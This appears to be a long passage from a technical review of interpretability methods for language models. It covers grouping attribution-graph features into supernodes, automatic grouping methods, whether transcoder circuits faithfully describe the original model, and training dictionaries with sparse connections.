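One feature that was kept only because of its synergy with others is active on tokens beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". It had a synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names five layers later, perhaps because a word that starts with J is more likely to be a name. Its synergy with a feature specific to "Jacob" was −0.375, since the two provide much the same evidence.

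### Why features need grouping

Pruning leaves many features that do nearly the same thing. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context of the word. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one unit, called a supernode.

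One reason for such near-duplicates is feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns several narrow features instead of a general one. To see how extensive splitting is, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Larger CLTs seemed to have less general features. A smaller CLT might have broader features, but it would capture less of what the model does.

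A related problem is feature absorption. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for US cities may not respond to those two. It then effectively represents US cities except New York and Los Angeles, so anyone who labels it "US cities" will expect it in graphs where it doesn't appear.

It isn't always clear whether several narrow features reflect the dictionary or the model. Lindsey and colleagues describe models that predict a rhyme for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split a single rule into several features. A supernode for "rhymes with bent" would simplify the diagram in both cases, but if the model does combine several rules, it would hide part of the mechanism.

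### How people choose supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues group features into "supernodes" according to the claim they want to illustrate, without a fixed rule. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. In general, they want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. A group can also include a feature with several meanings if one of them is relevant. For example, their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

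The edge between two supernodes can be computed by taking the share of each target feature's input that comes from the source group, then averaging these shares over the target group. Each feature is weighted by the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose a target group has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 0.6 of it from the source. The second gets 0.8 of its input from the first feature and only 0.1 from the source. The second mostly repeats the first, so its weight is only 0.2, while the first has a weight of 1. The edge is then (0.6 + 0.02) / 1.2 = 0.52, whereas a plain average would be 0.35.

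The researchers also tried to group features automatically, by clustering them according to their decoder vectors or the edges of the graph, but report that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. This is understandable because their criteria for grouping vary with the prompt. The "Digital" features belong together here because of a letter, but might need to be separate in a prompt about computers.

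They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain. The diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem, so a low score wouldn't show that the interesting part was wrong. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not the diagrams in the papers. They also didn't measure how coherent the groups are, leaving that for readers to judge.

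### Automatic grouping

An expert can take one to two hours to annotate one graph by hand. Since 2025, several teams have tried to automate the work, and they differ mainly in what they take as evidence that two features belong together.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group SAE features that are active at the same time. They run Gemma-2-2B on a prompt and take the five most active features at each token and layer. They connect two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9. After they remove features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, each set of features that is still connected is a module. The method needs no gradients. But if "China" occurs once in the prompt and two features are active only on that word, their correlation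 is exactly 1, whatever the features mean. The modules therefore partly group features by position in the prompt.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group transcoder features by how they respond to additional prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes short probes such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The method records the token on which each feature is most active. For one type of feature, that is usually a content word, such as "Texas", and the feature is named after it. For a second type, it is usually a word like "is" just before "Austin", and the feature is named "Say (Austin)". A third type responds more diffusely to phrases that express a relationship. Features with the same type and name form a supernode. This sorted 39 features from the Dallas graph into 13 groups, the largest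 being "Say (Austin)" with 11 features. The thresholds that separate the types are set by hand.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by their causes and effects. They work with MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though the method also accepts dictionary features. For every neuron and prompt, they compute how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. If $r$ is the cosine similarity between two neurons' input contributions and $s$ that between their output contributions, the similarity of the neurons on that prompt is

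$$\frac{2\,r^{+}s^{+}}{r^{+}+s^{+}}$$

where $r^{+}$ and $s^{+}$ are $r$ and $s$ with negative values set to zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects might have $r=0.9$ and $s=-0.5$, and would get a similarity of 0. The team averages this over the prompts on which both neurons appear and applies a standard clustering algorithm.

Arora and colleagues want to group neurons so that the members of each group have similar roles and don't have opposing effects, and the groups are not too unequal in size. With 64 groups, their method put almost no pairs with entirely opposite effects in the same group, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method. But the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was only 0.19, so the roles of neurons may not fall into neat categories.

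The simplest approach is to have a language model group the features by their labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each transcoder feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph, based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then formed groups using the prompt and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigned the remaining features in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with 585.

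At that price, researchers can search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model pick ten for review. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model already represented the river, though the researchers treat such graphs as sources of hypotheses, not proof.

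This grouping method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, so it can group features with similar descriptions even if they have opposite effects on the output.

### Predicting interventions

The replacement and completeness scores can't show which of these groupings is best, because they depend only on which nodes a summary keeps. On five prompts, the features selected by probe prompting had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full pruned graphs. Sorting the same features into groups at random would give the same scores. Testing the groups themselves requires changing each group's features in the model and comparing the result with what the summary predicts.

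Deng and colleagues did this with questions that combine a concept and a relation, such as China and its capital. They switched off the module for China, strengthened the one for Nigeria, and checked whether the model answered "Abuja". They also swapped relations, for instance by asking for a capital and steering the model to name a language, and then swapped the concept and the relation together. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer.

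| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most important feature of each module gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the modules capture something that single features miss. The results for verbs were much worse, and swapping the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations, which have no fixed set of words to promote.

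The researchers also chose by hand which modules represented which concept or relation. For countries, they based this choice on how removing a module changed the model's answers, so the steering test isn't fully independent of it.

Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding Texas between Dallas and Austin. Their method produced a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Setting those features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This supports the labels but doesn't test them very precisely, because many influential features could have the same effect whatever their meaning.

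Birardi and Paulo include a control for this. They suppress the features labelled with one place, amplify those labelled with another, and see whether the answer changes to match. They then compare the result with that of intervening on other features that have the same total influence but weren't chosen by label. Only a difference between the two results would show that the grouping itself is informative.

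### Holding on new prompts

A summary of one prompt is more useful if it also describes similar prompts. When Birardi replaced Dallas with Oakland, changing the answer from Austin to Sacramento, about 64% of the selected features carried over. The overlap was 80 to 92% in the first two layers but at most 50% in layers 16 to 22, where features are more specific to the answer.

The groups matched better than the individual features did. The Oakland graph had groups for Oakland and California in place of Dallas and Texas, and a "Say (Sacramento)" group in the same range of layers as "Say (Austin)". The same roles (a city, its state, and features that promote the answer) therefore describe both graphs, although many of the features differ. But the two prompts differed only in the names, and the study didn't test paraphrases. With a French prompt and English probes, the method found no valid groups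 until Birardi added French probes.

In the coactivation study, the main module for China was the same whether the prompt asked about the country's capital or its currency. Deng and colleagues found the modules with one prompt wording and ran their steering experiments with another, which makes the results for countries more convincing. The modules for verbs depended more on the prompt.

Grouping by hand makes such comparisons difficult. Ameisen and colleagues point out that different features from the same category may be active on different prompts, so a supernode drawn for one prompt may contain none of the features that serve the same role on another. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts automatically, but in 2025 they described this as future work.

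### Agreement between analysts

If two people can draw different diagrams from the same graph, a diagram partly depends on who drew it. One could measure their agreement by checking, for every pair of features, whether both people put the two in the same group or both kept them apart. Most published comparisons instead measure how coherent a group or its label is.

Patel and colleagues compared their method with human annotations of 15 graphs. They gave a language model a description of a supernode, or group of features, and asked which of ten features belonged to it. The model was right for 67% of the human groups, 81% of the automatic groups of similar size, and 22% of the random groups. When it had to pick out passages that activate a group's features, it scored 82% on both the human and automatic groups. But two quite different groupings could get the same scores. The first test also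 favours a method that groups features by their descriptions, because it measures whether the descriptions fit together.

Arora and colleagues scored labels by having a language model use them to predict which tokens activate a group and which outputs the group promotes. For eight groups from the task about state capitals, the average correlation between predicted and actual values for inputs was 0.78 with human labels and 0.77 with automatic ones. For outputs, it was 0.65 with human labels and 0.81 with automatic ones. The automatic procedure has an advantage because it generates several labels and keeps the one with the best score. A person still decides how many groups to use, so two users of the same program could get different diagrams.

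Even experts can misread a feature when they have only the passages that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues, studying addition, at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually represented one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the mistake because they had plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels were also too coarse to show the known structure of addition.

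## Do these circuits describe the model or only its replacement?

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the output of an MLP layer, regardless of how it computes that output. An attribution graph shows the steps of the replacement model, so it explains the original model only if both take the same steps. Researchers use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the steps match, which can't be determined by comparing outputs. The same question arises for circuits in models trained to have few connections.

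A layer that squares its input and a replacement that copies its input agree perfectly on data containing only 0 and 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. For an input of 2, the layer gives 4 and the replacement gives 2. They also respond differently to small changes. If the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's output rises to 1.21 and the replacement's to 1.1. The local replacement model can hide a difference like this, because its error terms make it match the original exactly on one prompt, whatever the transcoder has learned.

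*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) connects the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. SAE features may be awkward units for studying a computation, but they don't misrepresent it. A transcoder can have features that are easy to label, make small errors on ordinary text, and still compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. Having to reproduce the model's activations after every layer gives some protection against this, just as two sorting programs that must hold the same list in memory after each step probably use the same algorithm. But the toy models described below show that a transcoder can meet this requirement and still be unfaithful.

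### Changing a feature in the original model

Researchers usually test a graph by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activation, let the rest of the model run, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The experiments on acronyms, Dallas and addition all worked this way. Their results depend on which layers the researchers change, how strongly they change them, and what they hold fixed.

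Choosing the layers is difficult because a CLT feature writes to many of them. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may partly cause layer 3's output, so adding the feature's vector at both layers while the model runs could count some of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance, hold the layers at those values, and let the model respond freely only after the range ends.

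This removes indirect effects within the range. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. The researchers therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink if the range extended further. For each group of features in this example, they used the range with the largest effect on the output.

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature from another prompt, they often make it much more active than it normally is. In the acronym example, reversing the activation of the group for saying an A in second position had only a minor effect on the output, while a change five times as strong had a clear one. That group contains one feature, compared with six in the group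 for saying a D. The researchers suspect they have to overcompensate because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism. But stronger changes take the model further from its normal activations, so they may reveal less about its normal behaviour.

They also keep attention patterns at the values from the unchanged run. This matches the assumption behind the graph, but it excludes any effect a feature has by changing where heads attend.

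With attention fixed, an experiment can hardly contradict a direct edge, because the edge from $A$ to $B$ and the effect of changing $A$ on $B$ both come from the same product of $A$'s decoder vectors and $B$'s encoder vector. If the range ends at $B$'s layer, the two must agree. Suppose that in the graph $A$ activates $B$, $B$ activates $C$, and $C$ promotes a word. Suppressing $A$ weakens $B$ almost automatically, so the informative test is whether $C$ also weakens and the word becomes less likely.

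### How well the graphs predict the results

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs beyond their selected examples. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature's activation changed, relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on the later one in the graph, counting all indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. Both quantities ignore signs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes activation from suppression.

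A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token and recorded how it affected the activations in each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length. The two results are therefore what one would expect if the replacement model got the size of the effect about right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

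The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes the next layer divide by a larger number, which limits the change. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

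The constant error terms probably contribute too. Suppose an MLP layer outputs $3u$ for some quantity $u$, and the transcoder's features account for only $2u$. When $u$ is 1, the error term supplies the missing 1. If an intervention sets $u$ to 0, the original layer outputs 0, but the local replacement model still outputs the 1 from the error term.

In the 18-layer model, larger dictionaries predicted the direction of changes slightly worse than smaller ones, and the magnitude much worse. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well as CLTs. The per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors then built up somewhat faster.

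The successful interventions in the case studies tested only part of what a graph predicts, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. They usually changed several features at once, used the layers where the effect was largest, and checked only whether other groups of features became stronger or weaker. In principle, a graph also predicts the effect of changing any single feature at any layer. Ameisen and colleagues found these predictions reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse further on, and concluded that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

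### What error nodes hide

Error nodes have no labels and no incoming edges, so nothing in a graph explains where their influence came from.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, this hides nearly the whole computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, in which the key words are written with scrambled letters and random capitals. The graph shows features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its cause. The graph doesn't show whether the model decoded the words and recognised a request for malware or reacted to the strange spelling itself. The CLT probably did badly here because the prompt is so unlike its training text, which is a serious drawback for studying how models respond to disguised requests.

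Researchers don't fully understand what errors contain. They partly contain concepts that have no feature, because dictionaries are too small to cover every concept a model represents. Some preliminary evidence also comes from SAEs, in the circuit that Gemma-2-2B uses to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. When researchers replaced the residual stream errors at the clause's last word with their average values, in all but the final two layers, the circuit's faithfulness score fell to 0.13. They then restored some of the later SAE features to their normal values. Restoring one important feature for plural subjects in layer 18 did nothing, but restoring the 25 most important features in that layer raised the score to about 0.6. Doing the same in layer 19 as well raised it to about 0.8, and restoring the top features of layers 16 to 21 brought back full performance.

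Much of the errors' influence therefore passes through a fairly small set of later features. The errors might contain unfinished versions of these features, which the model builds over several layers and an SAE on one layer doesn't capture. They might instead contain separate features that the SAEs missed. Restoring the later features would repair the circuit in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A test of whether errors contain logical combinations of simpler features was also inconclusive.

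### A feature for one repeated input

A transcoder can also be unfaithful when its errors are small. Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two features per number that appear in the formula.

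Olah then replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single input, $p$, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This feature is active on $p$ and outputs $p$, which is the correct answer. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because the special feature can reconstruct $p$ alone, while a faithful reconstruction takes three active features. How strongly the transcoder memorised $p$ depended on the product of $p$'s share of the data and the strength of the penalty.

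The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the special feature outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers of $p$. If the second number falls from 1 to 0.5, the original network outputs (1, 0.5, 1). The special feature now receives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In a graph for $p$, each of the three outputs would seem to depend on all three inputs, although in the original network each depends on only one.

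This suggests a remedy. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

Computing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation for a large model, but one can estimate the penalty with little computation by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy model, the penalty removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

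The Jacobian penalty may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active. Superposition also makes a perfect match undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the model's Jacobian contains traces of them, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it.

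### Two steps rewritten as one

CLTs have a further way of being unfaithful, because their features can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

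$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If $b$ is true and $a$ is false, $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1. When only one is true, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. Each quantity has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

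The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders can't do this, because their first-layer features can't write to the output of the second layer. Their second-layer features took $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as inputs, as the real neuron does.

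An intervention shows that the CLT's account is wrong. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, so $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Setting $e$ to zero before the second layer makes the real network compute $i$ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT gets the answer directly from a feature of the original inputs, so setting $e$ to zero should not change its output.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. On an input for which the answer is true, a faithful CLT needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one in total. That feature has an extra decoder vector, but this adds little to the penalty, which uses the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt N$. With 16 layers, that is 4, compared with a total of 16 for a separate feature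 in each layer.

The tanh in the penalty increases the advantage of using a single feature. For two layers, with activations and the constant $c$ equal to 1, two separate features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, while one feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of tanh(1.41) = 0.89. As the activations grow, the penalty approaches 2 for the pair and 1 for the single feature.

Memorisation is unusually easy when a network has only 16 possible inputs. If the task combined ten XORs instead of two, the answer would be true for 1,024 inputs, and a lookup table of this kind would need a feature for each. The researchers acknowledge that a CLT may have to learn the intermediate steps on larger problems.

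### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, a disproportionate number of their active features should be in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers.

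They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose fairly steadily from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. It is unclear how many prompts they used, since they report 60 in one place and 45 in another. Different groups trained the per-layer transcoders and the CLT, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result.

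Both results fit the theory but don't prove it, because a CLT is meant to merge repeated amplification into one early feature, and that would also move activity towards the early layers.

The MIT licence, a standard text that comes with much open-source software, is a more specific case. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. In the graph with per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce this answer. The first promotes forms of "sell", and the second is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the second group. Its main features connect mostly to the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply memorised the text.

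The researchers then looked for the verb features in new prompts. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at 0.7 times their normal strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, which the model can't have memorised.

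This is good evidence that the verb features represent something general and can affect Gemma's output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them to recite the licence, because strongly changing a direction that promotes present-tense verbs might alter the verb form in many contexts. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

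### A circuit that was already known

It is hard to tell which of two graphs is wrong without a known answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* therefore uses the end-year task, in which the model predicts the year a war ended from the year it started. Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the start year and promote years after it.

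Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how much each feature promoted each possible end year.

Some of the results resembled the known circuit. The most influential features tended to promote later years, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But the feature with the strongest edge to "18" depended very little on the start year. It strongly promoted years above 60, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. One narrow feature affected the output only when the start year was 11. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.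 The feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones was active in ordinary text before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

These differences don't show that the CLT is unfaithful. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many, which may have filtered out irrelevant neurons. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct contribution to the output separately, although several features together might implement the comparison more cleanly than any one alone. The neuron-based account was also only partial. To find out which description is closer to the model, someone would have to derive conflicting predictions from the two and test them on GPT-2.

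### When merging steps matters

Merging layers also has advantages. A person learns little from reading the same label seven times, as in the chain of Copenhagen features from the per-layer transcoders. A long chain is also fragile, because the trace breaks at any step where the dictionary lacks the right feature. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing all seven is only 48%. A CLT avoids this risk by merging the steps.

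Merging layers is faithful when they add to the same feature without relying on one another, because they then act like a single large layer that one CLT feature describes well. If a later layer uses the result of an earlier one to compute something new, merging them hides a step. The XOR network paper proposes testing for this by blocking the information that passes from the earlier layer to the later one. The behaviour should survive in the first case and fail in the second.

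*fmxcoders* (2026) reports that in standard crosscoders, on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature is active, even though the feature's decoder vectors have similar lengths across layers. The lengths alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a feature belongs to all of those layers.

People also disagree about how much hidden steps matter. In an online discussion of the XOR network, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. He suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, where its lookup table would probably fail. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would be identical. In his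 view, the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solved the task.

The two positions are closer if predictions include the results of interventions. Interrupting the repeated addition halfway gives a different result from interrupting the school method. So anyone who wants to edit a model, or check whether it carried out the intermediate steps of a calculation, needs to know the steps it actually used, even if another method would always give the same outputs. The shorter graph may be enough for someone who only wants to know which words in a prompt led to an answer.

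The researchers suggest changing the sparsity penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes to $N$ layers would then incur about the same penalty as $N$ separate features. They hadn't tried this when they described it, but a reader who tried a similar change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of layer pairs that need decoders from about 3,200 to 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would also prevent a feature from skipping most of the model, though it could still take a shortcut within five layers.

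## Can models or dictionaries be trained so that few units interact?

Pruning a graph deletes many small connections that together may matter. If training favoured few connections, there would be less to delete. Researchers have tried this both by describing existing models with units that have few connections and by training new transformers in which most weights are zero.

An SAE already makes activity sparse, meaning that few features are active at once, but this doesn't guarantee sparse connections, where each feature depends on few others. Suppose a layer computes 100 output features from 100 input features, with a weight from every input to every output. If each token activates only two inputs, each output has only two causes on that token, but describing the layer for all tokens takes 10,000 weights. If each output instead has weights from only two inputs, 200 weights describe the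 layer completely, even when every token activates all 100 inputs, although features that are active on every token are hard to label. Sparse activity keeps the graph for one prompt small, but a readable account of all prompts also needs sparse connections.

### Rotating the directions of a layer

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find better directions without adding any. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that a suitable rotation could separate them. They first find the principal components of the layer's activations and drop those with almost no variance. Working backwards from the last layer, they then compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions on every data point. They stack these Jacobians, take the right singular vectors as the new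 directions, and drop any that hardly affect the next layer.

For example, suppose the next layer computes

$$y_1=2(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=x_1-x_2$$

Each output depends on both inputs, which makes four connections. The singular vectors point along $p=x_1+x_2$ and $q=x_1-x_2$. Since $y_1=2p$ and $y_2=q$, only two connections remain. This method would drop a third direction, $x_3$, that varied a great deal but affected neither output, whereas a method based on variation alone would keep it.

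In a small image classifier and a transformer that does modular addition, the method found directions that mattered more to the computation and interacted more sparsely than the directions of greatest variation. It brought no substantial improvement in two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, where the interactions were sparser in some cases but still fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret. Superposition may be the reason, because no rotation can separate more features than the layer has dimensions. But this is uncertain, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not shown that their directions give the sparsest possible interactions over a whole dataset.

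### Penalising the derivatives between features

Dictionaries allow more features than dimensions, so the next step was to train SAEs to have sparse connections too. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to understanding a Python function, which is manageable with five arguments but nearly impossible with 32,000. The crosscoder penalty that made each neuron depend mainly on one feature has a similar aim.

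Farnik and colleagues train two SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP layer and one on its output $y$. Let $J_{ij}$ be the rate at which output feature $i$ changes with input feature $j$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

up to constant factors, where $k$ is the number of features each SAE keeps active on a token. Because the last term adds up absolute values, it favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. If an output feature has four derivatives of 0.5, they add up to 2. A single derivative of 1 gives a vector of the same length but adds only 1.

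This term is practical to compute because only the active features count. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians have about a trillion entries, but $k=32$ leaves only 32 × 32 = 1,024 per token, which can be computed with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes, slightly longer than the 66 minutes that two ordinary SAEs would take at 33 minutes each.

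In tests on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the method greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. With a moderate $\lambda$, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of ordinary SAEs, and the features scored about the same in an automated interpretability test. A larger $\lambda$ made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

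The sparsity could come from the SAEs rather than the model, since the penalty might produce sparse derivatives in any model. To test this, Farnik and colleagues applied the method to transformers with random weights. The derivatives were much sparser in the trained models, where the penalty also made a larger relative difference. This is evidence that ordinary training produces some sparse structure, which the penalty helps to expose.

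A derivative describes only small changes, so the team also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from an input feature's activation, which is typically 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs of input and output features, the derivative almost exactly predicted how much the output feature changed. Since most derivatives are close to zero, some of this agreement may come from pairs with hardly any connection. The test also changed only one input at a time, so it misses joint effects.

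The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time and does not cover attention. The derivatives become small but not exactly zero, so someone still has to choose a threshold. The penalty applies to each token separately, so an output feature could have two strong inputs on every token and still depend on hundreds of different inputs across a large text.

### Switching connections on or off

A sparsely connected CLT deals with both the threshold and the variation between tokens. It multiplies each virtual weight $V_{st}$ from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ by a mask $M_{st}$, which is either 0 or 1:

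$$a_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,a_s\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. The mask is the same on every prompt, so two features are either always or never connected. Suppose a feature has virtual weights of 0.9, 0.05 and −0.4 from three earlier features with activations 1, 2 and 1. Its full input is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the mask removes the second connection, the input is 0.5. The negative weight stays, so the method can keep inhibitory connections. Rankings based on joint activity tend to miss these. The method can also remove interference between features that are never active together.

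The mask and the features are trained together. Each possible connection has a score between 0 and 1, and it is on when the score exceeds 0.5. This threshold has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if the scores themselves were the mask. A penalty pushes the scores down so that fewer connections stay on. SAEs on the attention outputs supply further features, while the attention patterns and normalisation still come from the original model.

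Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the first run, features take the model's real activations as input. In the second, their only inputs are the contributions of earlier features they are connected to and a direct contribution from the token embeddings. The loss includes the reconstruction error of both runs. If training used only the second run, errors in early layers would disrupt the training of later ones, and the dictionaries might reproduce the model's activations through steps quite different from the model's own.

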